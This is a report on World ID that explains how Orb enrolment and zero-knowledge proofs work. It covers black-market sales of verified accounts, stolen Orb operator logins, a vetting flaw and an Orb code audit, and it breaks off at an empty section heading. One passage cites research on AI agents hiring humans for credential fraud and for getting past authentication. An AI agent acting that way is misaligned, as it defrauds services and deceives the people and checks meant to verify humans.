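# Black-market sales of World ID accounts and security failures among Orb operators

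## How a World ID is issued, and what can be sold or stolen

World is an identity and cryptocurrency project that issues a digital credential, the World ID, to people who let a device called the Orb photograph their face and irises. They can use it to show a website or app that they are human and have no other account in the system, without revealing who they are. This is usually called proof of personhood, though World now calls it "proof of human". In countries that allow it, verified users also receive the project's token, WLD. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explained that the project wants to give everyone a basic income and a way to prove they are human because artificial intelligence may take many people's jobs and make humans hard to tell from bots.

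Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, conceived the project with Max Novendstern and Alex Blania, and it was called "Worldcoin" until October 2024. The company Tools for Humanity develops the Orb and World App, the phone wallet that holds a user's tokens and the secret key to their World ID. According to Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity*, the company passed stewardship of the protocol to an independent foundation, World Foundation, before the public launch in July 2023. On 24 July 2026, the foundation counted more than 39 million members, of whom more than 18 million had an Orb verification, so more than half had joined without an iris scan (World Foundation, 2026).

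Since 2023, journalists have reported that people who had passed the scan sold their verified accounts to strangers, and that thieves stole the logins of Orb operators. These operators are independent businesses and contractors who run the scanning devices, and the project has paid them for sign-ups. Neither the sales nor the thefts required anyone to fool the scanner, and the steps of an enrolment make it fairly clear why.

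### One enrolment, step by step

The protocol chapter of the project's 2023 whitepaper, which is still available as WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, describes the steps for issuing a World ID in detail. World has since rebuilt the store of iris codes and the registry of keys described there.

Issuance begins when a person installs World App. When first opened, the app generates a pair of keys for the World ID. The private key is a series of random bytes. The public key, or "identity commitment", is a hash of those bytes, which anyone who has them can easily compute but which is infeasible to reverse. The app also generates a second, ordinary pair of keys for an Ethereum wallet, which controls the money. Neither pair is derived from the person's eye, a point the cryptographer Matthew Green stressed in *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin* after reading the documentation and some of the contract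 code.

At the Orb, the app displays a QR code and the person holds it up to the device. The phone and the Orb never connect, so the Orb receives no information about the phone or its network. The Orb checks that the person is human, runs further fraud checks and photographs both irises. It then converts the pictures, on its own hardware, into a string called an iris code. *The Orb's Eye*, by Annett, Keagle and Giordano, gives the code's length as 12,800 digits. Two photographs of the same iris always differ slightly, and eyes change a little with age, so a program has to compare codes by how much they differ instead of looking for an exact match. World uses the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings differ.

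Next, the Orb puts the iris code and the identity commitment into one message, signs it with its secure element (a chip that protects the device's signing key) and sends it to a server. The server first confirms that the signature comes from a trusted Orb. It then performs deduplication by comparing the new code x with every stored code c₁ to c_N, and lets the person through only if the smallest distance d(x, cᵢ) is large enough. If the new code is too close to a stored one, the system treats the person as already having a World ID.

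If the code passes, the server keeps a copy for future comparisons and forwards the identity commitment. Another program adds that commitment, in a batch with others, to a list on the Ethereum blockchain. The list has one public key for each enrolled person and no iris codes. From then on, the system counts that public key as a unique human, and the matching private key is stored on a particular phone.

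How much eye data the project keeps depends on the year and on the user's choices. An explainer it issued as Worldcoin states that the Orb always deletes the images. In 2023, however, users could opt into "data custody". Green wrote that the project also stored those users' raw scans, encrypted with a key it presumably held itself. Tools for Humanity also kept a record linking each iris code to its identity commitment. World later moved the codes to secure multi-party computation, which here lets several parties jointly check whether two codes match without showing one another their inputs.

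### Using the ID at an application

Suppose a website runs a ballot that gives every human one vote. It sends the app a request containing a context, which identifies the ballot, and a message, which here is the user's choice. When the user approves, the phone computes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. The statement is roughly "I know the private key to one of the public keys on the list", and the checker doesn't learn which public key it is.

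Something still has to stop the same person from voting twice, and this is the job of the nullifier. The phone computes it as a hash of the private key and the context:

nullifier = H(private key, context)

The same key always gives the same nullifier for the same ballot, and an apparently unrelated one anywhere else. The proof also guarantees that the phone computed it correctly. The website keeps a list of the nullifiers it has received and rejects repeats. Two websites that pool their lists cannot match up their users, according to *World ID*, a page in Worldcoin's developer documentation.

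In another example from the protocol chapter, every human may claim a token once a month. The context combines the address of the paying contract with the current month, and the message is the address of the wallet that should receive the token. The context changes each month, so the same key yields a new nullifier and can claim another token. Whoever has the private key can therefore choose the receiving wallet each month.

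### A proof about a key

World ID uses the iris only at enrolment, and every later check relies on a proof about a key. Green noted that because these proofs use only the key material in the wallet, people can sell their identity data once the Orb has scanned them. The protocol chapter states that after a successful check, developers can be confident that a confirmed human who has not acted in this context before started the action. That is true as long as the person who enrolled still has the key. The proof itself guarantees only that some human once passed an Orb and that nobody has used this key in this context before.

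Deduplication checks a newcomer against everyone who enrolled earlier, while authentication checks whether the person using a credential is the person who received it. A system can be excellent at deduplication and do no authentication, and the 2023 protocol came close to that.

The privacy protections make this gap harder to monitor. If someone uses a hundred bought accounts on a website, the site receives a hundred unrelated nullifiers, just as it would from a hundred strangers. In the 2023 design, however, the phone sent its public key to an indexing service before computing a proof, so the service could link public keys to internet addresses. The whitepaper calls this a minor privacy breach and suggests an anonymising network as a remedy. The indexing service was also one of the few places where someone careless enough to use many accounts over a single connection might have been detected.

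WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at Scale*, a chapter from an older version of the whitepaper, lists among its requirements that a proof of personhood be "personbound", meaning "hard to sell or steal (i.e. transfer) and hard to lose". The chapter therefore calls for authentication that makes impersonation difficult. These goals can conflict, because a backup that lets someone restore an account after breaking their phone also lets them transfer it to a buyer's phone. Recovery that depends on the original owner's body would make accounts harder to sell, since a seller could take the money and then reclaim the account, and buyers who knew this would presumably pay less.

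Some services now authenticate the person using a World ID. In April 2026, World announced a three-way match for Zoom video calls. It compares the image that the Orb signed at enrolment, a live selfie on the participant's phone (a check the company calls Face Auth) and the video frame that other people on the call see. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) adds that companies decide for themselves when to require such proof. If an application does not require it, anyone who controls the key can use the World ID there.

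The older developer documentation described a World ID as living in the user's device "and only in their device". Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that version 4.0 of the protocol replaced this model with an account that works across several devices. The owner can authorise more than one key, and can replace or revoke them. A separate World ID app followed, and EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that existing proofs appear in it once the user signs in. These changes could make accounts easier to sell but also riskier to buy, because a seller could in principle authorise a buyer's device without handing over a phone, then revoke its access the next day.

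### Accounts, irises, logins and Orbs

"Hacked" and "sold" can refer to four quite different things in this system, and the damage differs a good deal between them.

The buyer of a verified account gets the World ID's private key and usually the wallet, including any WLD it holds or can still claim. The account's value should rise as more services treat a World ID as a person. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta and Shopify among the companies with integrations. World has also introduced a tool that lets musicians reserve concert tickets for verified humans, which would give ticket touts a reason to buy many accounts. A World ID holder could also sell single actions without handing over the account, because a request for proof can arrive as a QR code that the holder scans for a paying stranger.

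The supply of genuine accounts is limited because each one began with a real person in front of an Orb, and deduplication should stop that person from enrolling again to sell another. Account sales therefore don't change the figure of 18 million scanned humans, but they undermine the assumption that 18 million different people control the accounts.

Stealing iris images or iris codes would cause a lasting loss of privacy, because people cannot change their irises, but it would not let the thief into anyone's account or wallet, because no key is derived from the eye. The stolen data would also be of little help with false enrolments. The server would reject an enrolled person's code as a duplicate, and it accepts anyone else's code only if an Orb has signed it. This assessment depends on World continuing to use irises only for deduplication. Green worried that the company would come under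 pressure to let people recover lost wallets with their eyes, which would make iris data worth stealing for money.

The enrolment sequence described in the whitepaper does not use an operator's login. The user's phone generates the private key, the Orb signs with its own key, and neither device shares its secret key with the operator. A stolen login therefore does not by itself yield a World ID or a picture of an eye, but it does expose whatever the operator's software displays or controls. How much that is depends on how the company built the software.

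The most damaging thing to lose would be an Orb's signing key. The protocol chapter describes the Orb as the only trusted component in the verification. Someone who extracted the key, or who got the sensors to accept artificial eyes, could submit invented iris codes, and well-made ones would pass deduplication because they would not resemble anyone else's. Account sales put real people's credentials in the wrong hands, but a compromised Orb could add people who do not exist. The plan, as Buterin summarised it, was to produce many Orbs and put them in public places around the world, far from the people who designed them.

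In 2023, stories about buyers in China and sellers in Cambodia dealt with verified accounts, while separate stories dealt with logins stolen from Orb operators. Press coverage has blurred this by describing people as "selling their iris", which often means only that they accepted WLD from the project in return for a scan. That exchange is open to objection, and Green was uneasy about unsupervised contractors collecting data in poor communities, but it is the project's ordinary way of signing people up. Even specialist writing can confuse the terms. Annett and colleagues equate the iris code with the World ID, which makes the reward for a scan look like the price of an identity. Fintech News Singapore (2026) is more exact when it describes a Singapore police inquiry into the suspected unlicensed buying and selling of accounts and tokens. Someone who accepts WLD for a scan also gets a working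 account, which they can then sell to somebody else.

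## The trade in verified accounts

In the cases journalists and police have described, a recruiter usually approached someone with little interest in World, offered them cash to look into an Orb, and made sure the new World ID ended up on another person's phone. Few people enrolled for their own reasons and later decided to sell.

The weak point was the link between the scan and the phone. The Orb attaches a scan to whichever copy of World App produced the QR code it is shown, so a recruiter can lend someone a phone with the app installed and take it back after the scan. The recruit can also hold up a copy of a code from a buyer's phone, which may be in another country. Either way, the person being scanned never has sole control of the private key. "Selling an account" is a loose description, because many of these people enrolled on a stranger's behalf and never had an account of their own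 to sell.

### Buyers in mainland China, 2023

On 18 May 2023, two months before WLD launched, the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported on Twitter that people in mainland China were buying iris verifications from Cambodia and Africa. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) reported prices starting at $30. The crypto news site ForkLog reproduced part of the tweet, which mentions a Cambodian village and a $20 reward for registering.

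Six days later, CoinDesk's *Black Market for Worldcoin Credentials Pops Up in China* (2023) described listings on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. Prices ranged from RMB 9.9 ($1.41) for a download of World App, which was not available in mainland China, to RMB 499 (about $71) for full verification. Interest had jumped that month, possibly because Altman testified before the US Congress on 16 May. Searches for the project on the messaging app WeChat peaked two days after the testimony, up 225% from the previous day.

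These buyers were speculating on the free tokens that the project had promised to people who signed up. The tokens did not exist yet, and a World ID had few other uses. CoinDesk noted that Chinese traders already bought credentials for crypto exchanges on similar black markets to get around restrictions at home.

The company admitted that the trade existed, and its spokesperson told The Block that there had been "a few hundred instances" of people accepting incentives to sign up for a World ID that then went to a third party's World App. With more than 1.7 million sign-ups at the time, that would be well under 0.1 per cent. The company also corrected early headlines, saying that people were trading verified World IDs, not iris scans, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder’s Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data*.

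Neither the news outlets nor the company documented much. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* noted that BlockBeats had not made clear whether the scans on offer were genuine or had been used successfully. CoinDesk reviewed listings but did not report buying from one, and a listing is weak evidence of a sale. The company's statement, as these outlets quoted it, gave no time period, countries or counting method for the few hundred cases.

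After the token's launch, Jessy, a reporter for the Chinese outlet Golden Finance, interviewed a reseller called Allen, who had run the business in Kenya for about three months alongside a full-time job. His local staff took hired workers to Orb sites, and buyers in China found the resulting accounts on Xianyu, an online marketplace. The workers at first received $1 per scan. Competition between resellers raised this to $3, and Allen's total cost per account rose from $6 or $7 to between $9 and $12. Much of the increase went on tips to staff at the Orb sites, who would almost certainly have noticed the same people arriving with one group after another.

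Allen said that accounts sold for $40 each and that one site produced up to 100 a day. At a cost of $6 each, the daily profit would be up to about $3,400, a little more than the 20,000 yuan he claimed for the best days. He had five crews working different sites and thought that about a dozen Chinese teams were doing the same. If each team had been as large as his, they would have produced roughly 5,000 or 6,000 accounts a day, which is consistent with his guess of "thousands". In ten days at that rate, they would have produced more than 50,000 accounts, about 3% of the project's sign-ups as of May.

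Allen's estimate is far higher than the company's figure of a few hundred, but the two may not cover the same weeks. The company made its statement on 18 May, while Allen variously placed the peak in May and early June. Allen, a pseudonymous trader, was also guessing at the size of his competitors' business. His description of how it ended seems more reliable, because he saw it himself. He said a site without resellers enrolled about ten people a day, so regional managers noticed the sites enrolling many times that number and suspended verification in Kenya for a week. He also claimed that the project had tolerated the practice early on because growth impresses investors, but he offered no evidence beyond that motive.

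### Berlin, spring 2024

By March 2024 WLD was trading at several dollars, so the sign-up grant alone was worth more than it cost to obtain. A recruiter no longer needed a buyer in another country to make a profit.

DL News' *Worldcoin’s eyeball-scanning stations were gamed by hustlers who exploited the homeless* reports, citing people with direct knowledge of the Berlin sites, that recruiters gave people a cheap smartphone, sent them to an Orb and promised them up to €50. The recruits then returned the phones, and the recruiters collected the tokens. Some recruits were refugees, homeless people or people addicted to drugs. Other recruiters first used referral codes, which earn existing users extra WLD, to bring in members of their own community, and later approached strangers in shopping malls. Staff began to turn away people who could not explain why they wanted a scan, and one refusal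 led to a ten-person brawl.

DL News estimated that a single group could have collected 95,000 WLD in March and April, worth about $685,000 at the average price over those 61 days. Each sign-up earned 10 WLD at once and another 3 within a day, so the implied number of people is easy to work out:

95,000 WLD ÷ 13 WLD per sign-up ≈ 7,300 sign-ups

$685,000 ÷ 7,300 sign-ups ≈ $94 per sign-up

The $685,000 is revenue, and the profit would have been much smaller. If every recruit had received the full €50, or about $54, the group would have paid out nearly $400,000 and kept about $290,000 before paying for phones and helpers.

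The calculation rests on one anonymous source's estimate that roughly half of the questionable scans in Berlin were for this group. DL News did not publish the number of questionable scans it started from, but working backwards gives about 14,600, or 240 a day. One Berlin site averaged 200 sign-ups a day that spring, including genuine users, so the estimate can only be right if recruiters were active at several sites. The report describes incidents at more than one site, so this is possible, but nobody has confirmed it. In a general reply to DL News, the Worldcoin Foundation said that it has fraud prevention measures and investigates claims of fraud.

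It is also unclear what happened to the World IDs. The report traces the tokens but does not describe anyone reselling the accounts. The recruiters may have kept 7,300 working credentials, or they may have wiped the phones and reused them for the next recruits.

Michael Will, head of the Bavarian data protection authority, was then finishing an investigation into how the project handled biometric data. He told DL News that he knew of groups paying people to be scanned, but that his investigation did not cover this.

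### Singapore, 2024

Police in Singapore found a law that they could apply to the trade in World ID accounts. Sun and Chia visited a shopping mall there six times in May and June for *Queues spotted in S’pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency* (*The Straits Times*, 2024). Most of the people they saw queuing for the Orb were migrant workers following the instructions of an agent, who helped each of them create an account. One worker said that they received about S$45 on average for handing over the account and its tokens, and that "no one is forced into this."

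Indian and Bangladeshi workers said the tokens they were offered were worth less than S$100, but when one of the reporters opened an account in May, the offer was 67 tokens, worth about S$200. The project varied its grants, so the workers may have qualified for less, or they may not have known what they were giving up.

On 7 August 2024 the Singapore Police Force (2024) announced the arrest of four men and a woman. Investigators believed that three of the men had recruited people on behalf of third parties to hand over their accounts and tokens for cash. The fourth man and the woman allegedly bought some of these and arranged deliveries. Officers seized more than 200 mobile phones. This is the best physical evidence of the trade, although the police did not state how many of the phones held a World ID. Wong (2024) reported in *7 under police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin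 accounts* that seven people were under investigation by September. The five who had been arrested were apparently among them.

The police relied on the Payment Services Act 2019, which requires a licence for businesses that deal in digital payment tokens or help others to exchange them. A spokesman for the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, told Sun and Chia that issuing tokens is not in itself a regulated activity. That seems to be why the Act did not cover World, which gives tokens to its users. In a written parliamentary reply on 9 September, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong confirmed that the project does not perform a payment service under the Act. He added that people who buy or sell accounts and tokens as a business may be performing one, and that without a licence they risk a fine of up to S$125,000, three years in prison, or both.

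The suspected offence was therefore providing financial services without a licence, which did not depend on whether each World ID still represented the person who had enrolled. It is less clear that the Act would apply to a trader who dealt only in credentials with no tokens attached. The company told DL News (*Singapore warns against Worldcoin accounts trade in latest probe*) that the police were not investigating the project or Tools for Humanity and that the suspects had no affiliation with the project or its operations.

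Neither the police announcement nor the parliamentary reply mentions charges, and it remains unclear whether prosecutors ever brought any.

The migrant workers were not running a business, but they also took a legal risk. The police warned that people who let others use their accounts would be liable for any crimes those others committed with them. In 2023, a court sentenced a 26-year-old man to five weeks in prison under the same section of the Act, combined with a provision of the Penal Code, for letting someone else use his bank account (Singapore Police Force, 2023). A suspected victim of remittance fraud abroad had sent more than US$45,000 to the account. A World ID carries no name, so the police would presumably find it harder to trace one to the person who gave it up.

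### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Later coverage contains less new evidence than its volume suggests. The most widely repeated item, which several crypto sites reported, is a set of posts from April 2026 by ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of crypto fraud who advises the investment firm Paradigm. He accused the project of having "preyed on people from low-income countries" and of giving rise to a black market for verified accounts (Basu 2026, *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*). The new evidence was a screenshot that, according to Singh (2026) in *Paradigm’s ZachXBT Alleges Sam Altman’s Worldcoin (WLD) of Scam*, showed accounts for as little as $0.50 each on escrow platforms, which hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. ZachXBT added that the real market was on Telegram, according to AMBCrypto's *‘Prey’ on users?*. Traders Union's *ZachXBT сompares Worldcoin model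 to FTX tactics* calls the claims allegations.

The screenshot is some evidence that people were still advertising accounts in 2026, but it doesn't show how many were sold, and the reports mention no test purchase. The price is also odd, because a working, Orb-verified World ID for fifty cents would be one of the cheapest ways to impersonate a human online, at a time when Zoom and Tinder were starting to accept it. The sellers may have had accounts with nothing left to claim, accounts that their original owners could take back, or accounts without an Orb verification. It is hard to know which without buying one.

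A low price is consistent with the fall in the token's value. WLD dropped from a peak of $11.82 to about $0.24 in April 2026. At that rate, the 13 WLD that a Berlin sign-up earned in 2024 would have been worth about $3, so no recruiter could profitably pay €50 for them. The queues in Berlin had already vanished after the first large fall in 2024, when one person at a site told DL News that only two people came in on some days. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that WLD was still about 95% below its peak in October 2026. Recruiting people for the sign-up tokens has therefore lost most of its appeal, and any future demand is more likely to come from people who want the credential itself.

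Some of that demand may come from AI agents. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a paper on having a person vouch for every program that uses the web, cites research by Mehta on a marketplace where AI agents post paid tasks for humans. The tasks include credential fraud and getting past authentication, at a median price of $25. The paper doesn't link these tasks to World IDs, but $25 is well above what recruits in Kenya received for a scan.

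angelilu (2026), in *$20 for a face*, examined the wider trade in verified accounts for the Chinese outlet Foresight News. The passage on World repeats the 2023 story about Cambodia and Kenya. The new material is an interview with Maoli, who has sold verified accounts on dozens of crypto platforms for five years. He pays foreigners to complete the identity checks and warns every customer not to keep large sums in an account, because the original owner may reclaim it. He cannot supply accounts that demand a face scan at every login, as the foreigners "can't keep flying to China" to log in. He was talking about ordinary crypto platforms, but the same two problems would face anyone who deals in World IDs.

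Two Thai cases from the same period concerned the trade in tokens, which a user can sell while keeping the account, rather than the sale of accounts. In October 2025, the authorities raided an unlicensed WLD exchange at an Orb site and arrested a person. The company told Biometric Update that this person had no link to the company. In January 2026, Thailand's Securities and Exchange Commission filed a criminal complaint against five people who had openly offered to buy iris-scan tokens from the public, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thai SEC Prosecutes Individuals for Unauthorized OTC Crypto Dealing* (2026).

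The Nation Thailand's *DSI raids 5 sites in iris-scan-for-crypto case* (2026) reports that Thai investigators feared criminals could misuse the data of 1.2 million scanned Thais, for instance for mule accounts, which launderers use to move money under another person's name. The official update three weeks later, *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case of World Coin* (2026) from Thailand's Department of Special Investigation, covers consent and the handling of tokens but reports no sales of accounts.

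### Who gained, and how large the trade was

The recruiters gained the most. Allen's workers in Kenya received 2.5% to 7.5% of the price a Chinese buyer paid. In Singapore, S$45 was less than a quarter of the value of the reporter's tokens. Berlin recruits received more, up to about 57% of the average value of a sign-up. Operators could also gain, because the project paid them for each verification regardless of who ended up with the account.

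People had understandable reasons to accept such terms. Allen's workers refused payment in a dollar-linked cryptocurrency and wanted local cash, and he thought many Kenyans had phones too weak to run the app well. To someone in that position, a token grant is worth little without a middleman, and a few dollars for a short visit may be a fair offer. But they took on risks that nobody seems to have explained to them. Because of deduplication, someone who has given away a World ID cannot enrol again as a new person, which could matter a lot if more services come to require one. They could also be questioned about what the buyer did with the account. One of Allen's employees was held by police in Kenya and released only after paying nearly 250 yuan.

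The size of the trade is unknown, and the available figures cannot be combined into an estimate. They are the company's count of a few hundred cases, a reseller's guess of thousands a day, a Berlin estimate that implies about 7,300 sign-ups, and 200 phones in police storage. The Berlin figure equals 0.04% of the 18 million people who have an Orb verification today. These figures suggest that the trade is small relative to the whole system, but they come from the few places where reporters or police happened to investigate.

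Other systems have fared much worse. *Clear Human Web* cites a study of Idena, a proof-of-personhood network that verified people through tests they all took at the same time. Organisers built hidden pools of participants, at best paying them for access to their keys, and by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for World. An outsider would struggle to make one, because websites cannot link one buyer's accounts, and both the buyer and the people who went to the Orb have little reason to report the deal.

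## Stolen operator logins and weak vetting of operators

World leaves most face-to-face enrolment work to Orb operators, who find sites, hire helpers, persuade passers-by to look into the device and keep it running. Fortune (2021) reported that the company had sent out about 30 Orbs for a pilot in countries such as Chile, Kenya, Indonesia, Sudan and France. From an early stage, the project therefore depended on the honesty and computer security of small businesses far from its offices.

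### How operators were chosen and paid

The most detailed account of the early system is a spring 2022 BuzzFeed News report based on contracts, internal presentations and interviews with eight current and former operators. Applicants recorded a video introduction and wrote a pitch for their sign-up business. Successful applicants started with one Orb and a target of about 500 sign-ups a week, and the company encouraged them to hire sub-operators. Operators who missed 500 for two weeks in a row had to return the Orb, while those who exceeded 700 for two weeks became eligible for another.

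The company normally paid $3 per sign-up in tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and $6 for each one above the target. With a target of 500, an operator who signed up 700 people would have earned $2,700 that week before expenses. In March 2022 the company changed the terms in some markets. New users there could claim 2.50 WLD a week for ten weeks, and the operator received $5.30 if the user claimed at least three times but only $0.60 otherwise. If p is the share of users who claimed three times, the new terms matched the old flat rate when:

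5.30p + 0.60(1 − p) = 3.00, so p ≈ 0.51

Excluding the bonus, operators lost money unless just over half of their users kept returning to the app. They told BuzzFeed News that their earnings had fallen, and some announced a strike starting 1 April.

The change did address one kind of abuse, repeated sign-ups, because an account that nobody used earned the operator very little under the new terms. Under the flat rate, each successful scan had earned $3, and two operators said they could game the system by signing people up more than once. One described repeatedly scanning about 20 friends in a single night. Blania, the chief executive, agreed that repeated sign-ups had "definitely" occurred and said some early prototypes had not worked properly.

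Someone who buys an account for its tokens will probably claim them every week, while a passer-by who signed up for a free T-shirt may not bother. An operator paid in this way therefore had, if anything, a reason to prefer the buyer.

Operators continued to earn commission after the currency of their payments changed. WorldDAO's *Operations*, a chapter from the older whitepaper, states that operators first received USDC, another dollar-linked token, and moved to WLD after the 2023 launch where the law allowed. Blockworks reported that the project had always meant the USDC payments to be temporary. After the renaming in October 2024, World began taking $100 deposits from people who wanted to buy an Orb and become "Community Operators". The company told Protos, as reported in *World Network wants $100 deposit from users to work its orbs*, that it would pay them similarly to its existing contractors,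 though it had not yet published the terms.

### The stolen passwords

On 12 May 2023, Carly Page of TechCrunch reported in *Hackers stole passwords of Worldcoin Orb operators* that malware on operators' own devices had exposed their logins. TechCrunch's sources had seen the credentials of at least seven operators on the dark web in the previous six months, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin nears $100M funding round amid security concerns*. The malware could collect passwords saved in victims' browsers. The researchers thought that the operators had probably downloaded it by accident, and that nobody had singled out World.

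Biometric Update calls the malware "Worldline", almost certainly by mistake, since it also misuses that word for the project itself. The intended name was probably RedLine, a password stealer that was widespread at the time.

The passwords opened an online dashboard where operators managed their Orbs and, according to Gizmodo, could see information such as their earnings and sign-ups. It did not require two-factor authentication, so a thief needed only the password. It is less certain whether any thief logged in. Gizmodo's wording implies that hackers had access to the dashboard, while Biometric Update describes this only as a possibility. The figure of at least seven counts operators whose credentials somebody had seen, so the number of actual break-ins may be much higher or lower.

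Jannick Preiwisch, a spokesperson for the project, told TechCrunch that the attack had revealed no personal data and that operators could not access the personal data stored on their devices. Three months later, the security firm Trail of Bits examined the Orb's software. Its report, *Worldcoin Orb AppSec Code Review* (Czarnota, Cygan and Leightcap, 2024), gives some independent support to the second claim. When a user agreed to let the project keep images, the Orb encrypted them with a public key. The matching private key was not in the production software, so neither the Orb nor someone with only its operator's password could decrypt the files.

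The audit also helps to show what a thief could do with a stolen login at enrolment. An Orb's request to the server included the operator's ID, but the Orb's signature did not cover it. The ID seems to have labelled the sign-up, perhaps to decide who got paid, and it did not let anyone approve one. A thief who knew the ID would still have needed an Orb and a person to stand in front of it.

It remains unclear what "managing" an Orb meant. If the dashboard only displayed a device's status, the thief obtained business information about a small contractor, which might help someone trick the contractor later. If it accepted commands, the thief might have been able to disrupt a site. The company's reassurance was about users' data and did not settle this.

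It is also unclear what the company changed for operators afterwards. Requiring a second factor at login was the obvious fix and would have made the stolen passwords far less useful, but malware on an operator's computer can often copy a session that is already logged in.

### A way around the vetting

On 29 May 2023, less than three weeks after the TechCrunch report, the blockchain security firm CertiK told World about a flaw in how it admitted operators. An applicant could have become an operator without showing that they represented a real company, proving their identity or attending an interview. World fixed the flaw, and CertiK disclosed it on 3 August, ten days after the public launch.

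CertiK reported a weakness but no attack, and it is unclear whether anyone exploited it before the fix. The company behind World ID could have checked by comparing its list of operators with its interview records.

This flaw could have led to more serious harm than the stolen passwords. On its page for applicants, World says that people who pass the interview receive an Orb and training. An impostor might therefore have had private use of an Orb for as long as they met their targets. Delivery would have slowed them down, since one operator told BuzzFeed News that their Orb took five months to arrive.

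An impostor who obtained an Orb could have tried to extract its signing key and use it to register people who don't exist. WorldDAO's *Hardware* describes several obstacles. The secure element generates the private key internally and never releases it, the device starts only approved software, and opening the case should trigger its tamper detection. WorldDAO acknowledges in the chapter that no hardware is perfectly secure, but this attack would take rare skills.

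Running the Orb as intended and enrolling real people for a buyer would be much easier. Neither the impostor nor an operator who had passed every check would need technical skill to do it. An interview can weed out obviously unsuitable applicants, but the temptation comes later, when a reseller offers tips or an operator is about to miss a weekly target. The staff who took money from resellers in Kenya, and those who had to deal with recruiters at Berlin's Orb sites, faced this problem after they had been vetted.

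Identity checks also failed in a later case. Tools for Humanity cut ties with a business partner after learning of allegations against him, and told Business Insider that it had not known his real identity, as Biometric Update reported. The company said it then tightened its vetting of business partners and knew of no facts establishing a violation of the law. It is unclear whether he ever ran an Orb.

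### What the Orb audit covered

The Trail of Bits audit is the main outside evidence on the Orb's security. Three consultants worked on it from 7 to 26 August 2023, totaling six engineer-weeks. They had the source code and could log in to two test devices. Trail of Bits' *Worldcoin* (2023) lists 12 issues: one of high severity, three medium, one low, six informational and one undetermined. By the later review of fixes, the company had resolved seven, partly resolved three and left two open.

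The high-severity issue was in the code that reads the QR code on a user's phone. The Orb relied on an outside library that contained memory errors, and the library was set to read many other kinds of barcode as well. Czarnota and colleagues described how an attacker could gain control of the Orb by showing it a malicious barcode. They did not try to build such an attack, and they found no vulnerability that an attacker could directly exploit against the privacy and security goals they were testing. The company resolved the issue. An operator would have been especially well placed to try the attack, because they could show the device barcodes for hours unsupervised.

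The audit is good evidence that one version of the software handled iris data roughly as the company had claimed. It is much weaker evidence about the signing key, because its scope excluded the hardware, the secure element interface and the program that signs iris codes. The scope also excluded the company's servers and attacks by malicious employees. The auditors did not examine the operators' dashboard either, because it did not run on the Orb. In the source code, they found an access token for a "distributor" service, apparently left over from the operators' systems. The token had expired in April 2022, and the service no longer existed.

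A more thorough audit of the device would still have missed the account trade, because the scans in that trade are genuine. The project's bug bounty, which pays outside researchers to report flaws, has a similar gap because its rules on HackerOne exclude tricking Orb operators. The exclusion is a reasonable way to protect contractors from harassment, but it means the bounty does not test whether operators can be tricked.

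Operators have to be supervised at their sites. Khosla Ventures' *Operations Lead, US*, an advert for a job at World, lists training operators and auditing locations among the duties. WorldDAO's chapter on hardware states that outside organisations already audited operations, and suggests that a fuller audit might confirm that the Orb is where it should be, that its key is on the approved list and, optionally, that the number of people scanned matches the number of verifications recorded. These checks would catch an Orb that records verifications for people who don't exist, but not a site that enrols real people for a buyer.

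The chapter also suggests that the project could pay randomly chosen users to verify again at a different Orb, which looks more promising. Invented people could not turn up, so a compromised Orb would have an unusually low return rate. The same test should expose a dishonest operator, because someone who buys an account cannot match the iris scan used to create it. It is unclear whether World has ever tried this.

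### Refusing World IDs from a compromised Orb

The whitepaper's remedy for a compromised Orb is to remove the device's public key from the registry of approved Orbs, which stops it from creating more World IDs, and then to revoke the ones it has already issued. WorldDAO's chapter on operations extends this to cases where an organisation running Orbs turns out to be fraudulent, and suggests that the project might eventually need a body to investigate and decide such cases.

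Revocation works only if someone can tell which Orb issued a World ID. That information could reveal roughly where a person enrolled, so WorldDAO suggests storing it only on the user's phone, in a form the user can prove on demand. According to an older description, from when the project was called Worldcoin, the foundation would refuse the affected IDs for its own purposes, while other applications would take their own measures. A revoked World ID might therefore stop earning tokens but still work on a website that had not adopted the foundation's list.

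Revoking the World IDs issued by a compromised Orb would cancel genuine ones along with fakes, so it would mainly harm honest people who had used that Orb. At the 2022 target of 500 sign-ups a week, an Orb that went undetected for six months would have enrolled about 13,000 people. According to the older description, genuine users could "simply" have their World ID re-issued at any other Orb. That is reasonable in a city with several Orbs. In Hong Kong, however, Sun and Chia reported that the authorities raided six Orb operators in January 2024 over privacy concerns and ordered the project to cease operations that May, after which a user there would have had to travel abroad.

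Re-issuance also gives the person new nullifiers. A website would not recognize a returning user, so they would lose any reputation they had built up there, and a service that offers one reward per person might pay them twice. The project considered a gentler alternative, letting suspect World IDs expire after a period such as a year. This would give honest users time to reach another Orb, but the fake accounts would also keep working until then.

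Revocation on this scale might be worth the disruption if an Orb had verified thousands of people who don't exist. It is a poor response to a stolen dashboard password or to an operator who let a few dozen recruits through among thousands of ordinary users.

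## The company's fixes and what they leave open

The company has tried to curb account sales by tying each World ID more closely to the person who enrolled. It first changed the sign-up process in May 2023, and by April 2026 it had added a face check, accounts with several keys, and a way to cancel a World ID that someone else controls.

### Changes at sign-up

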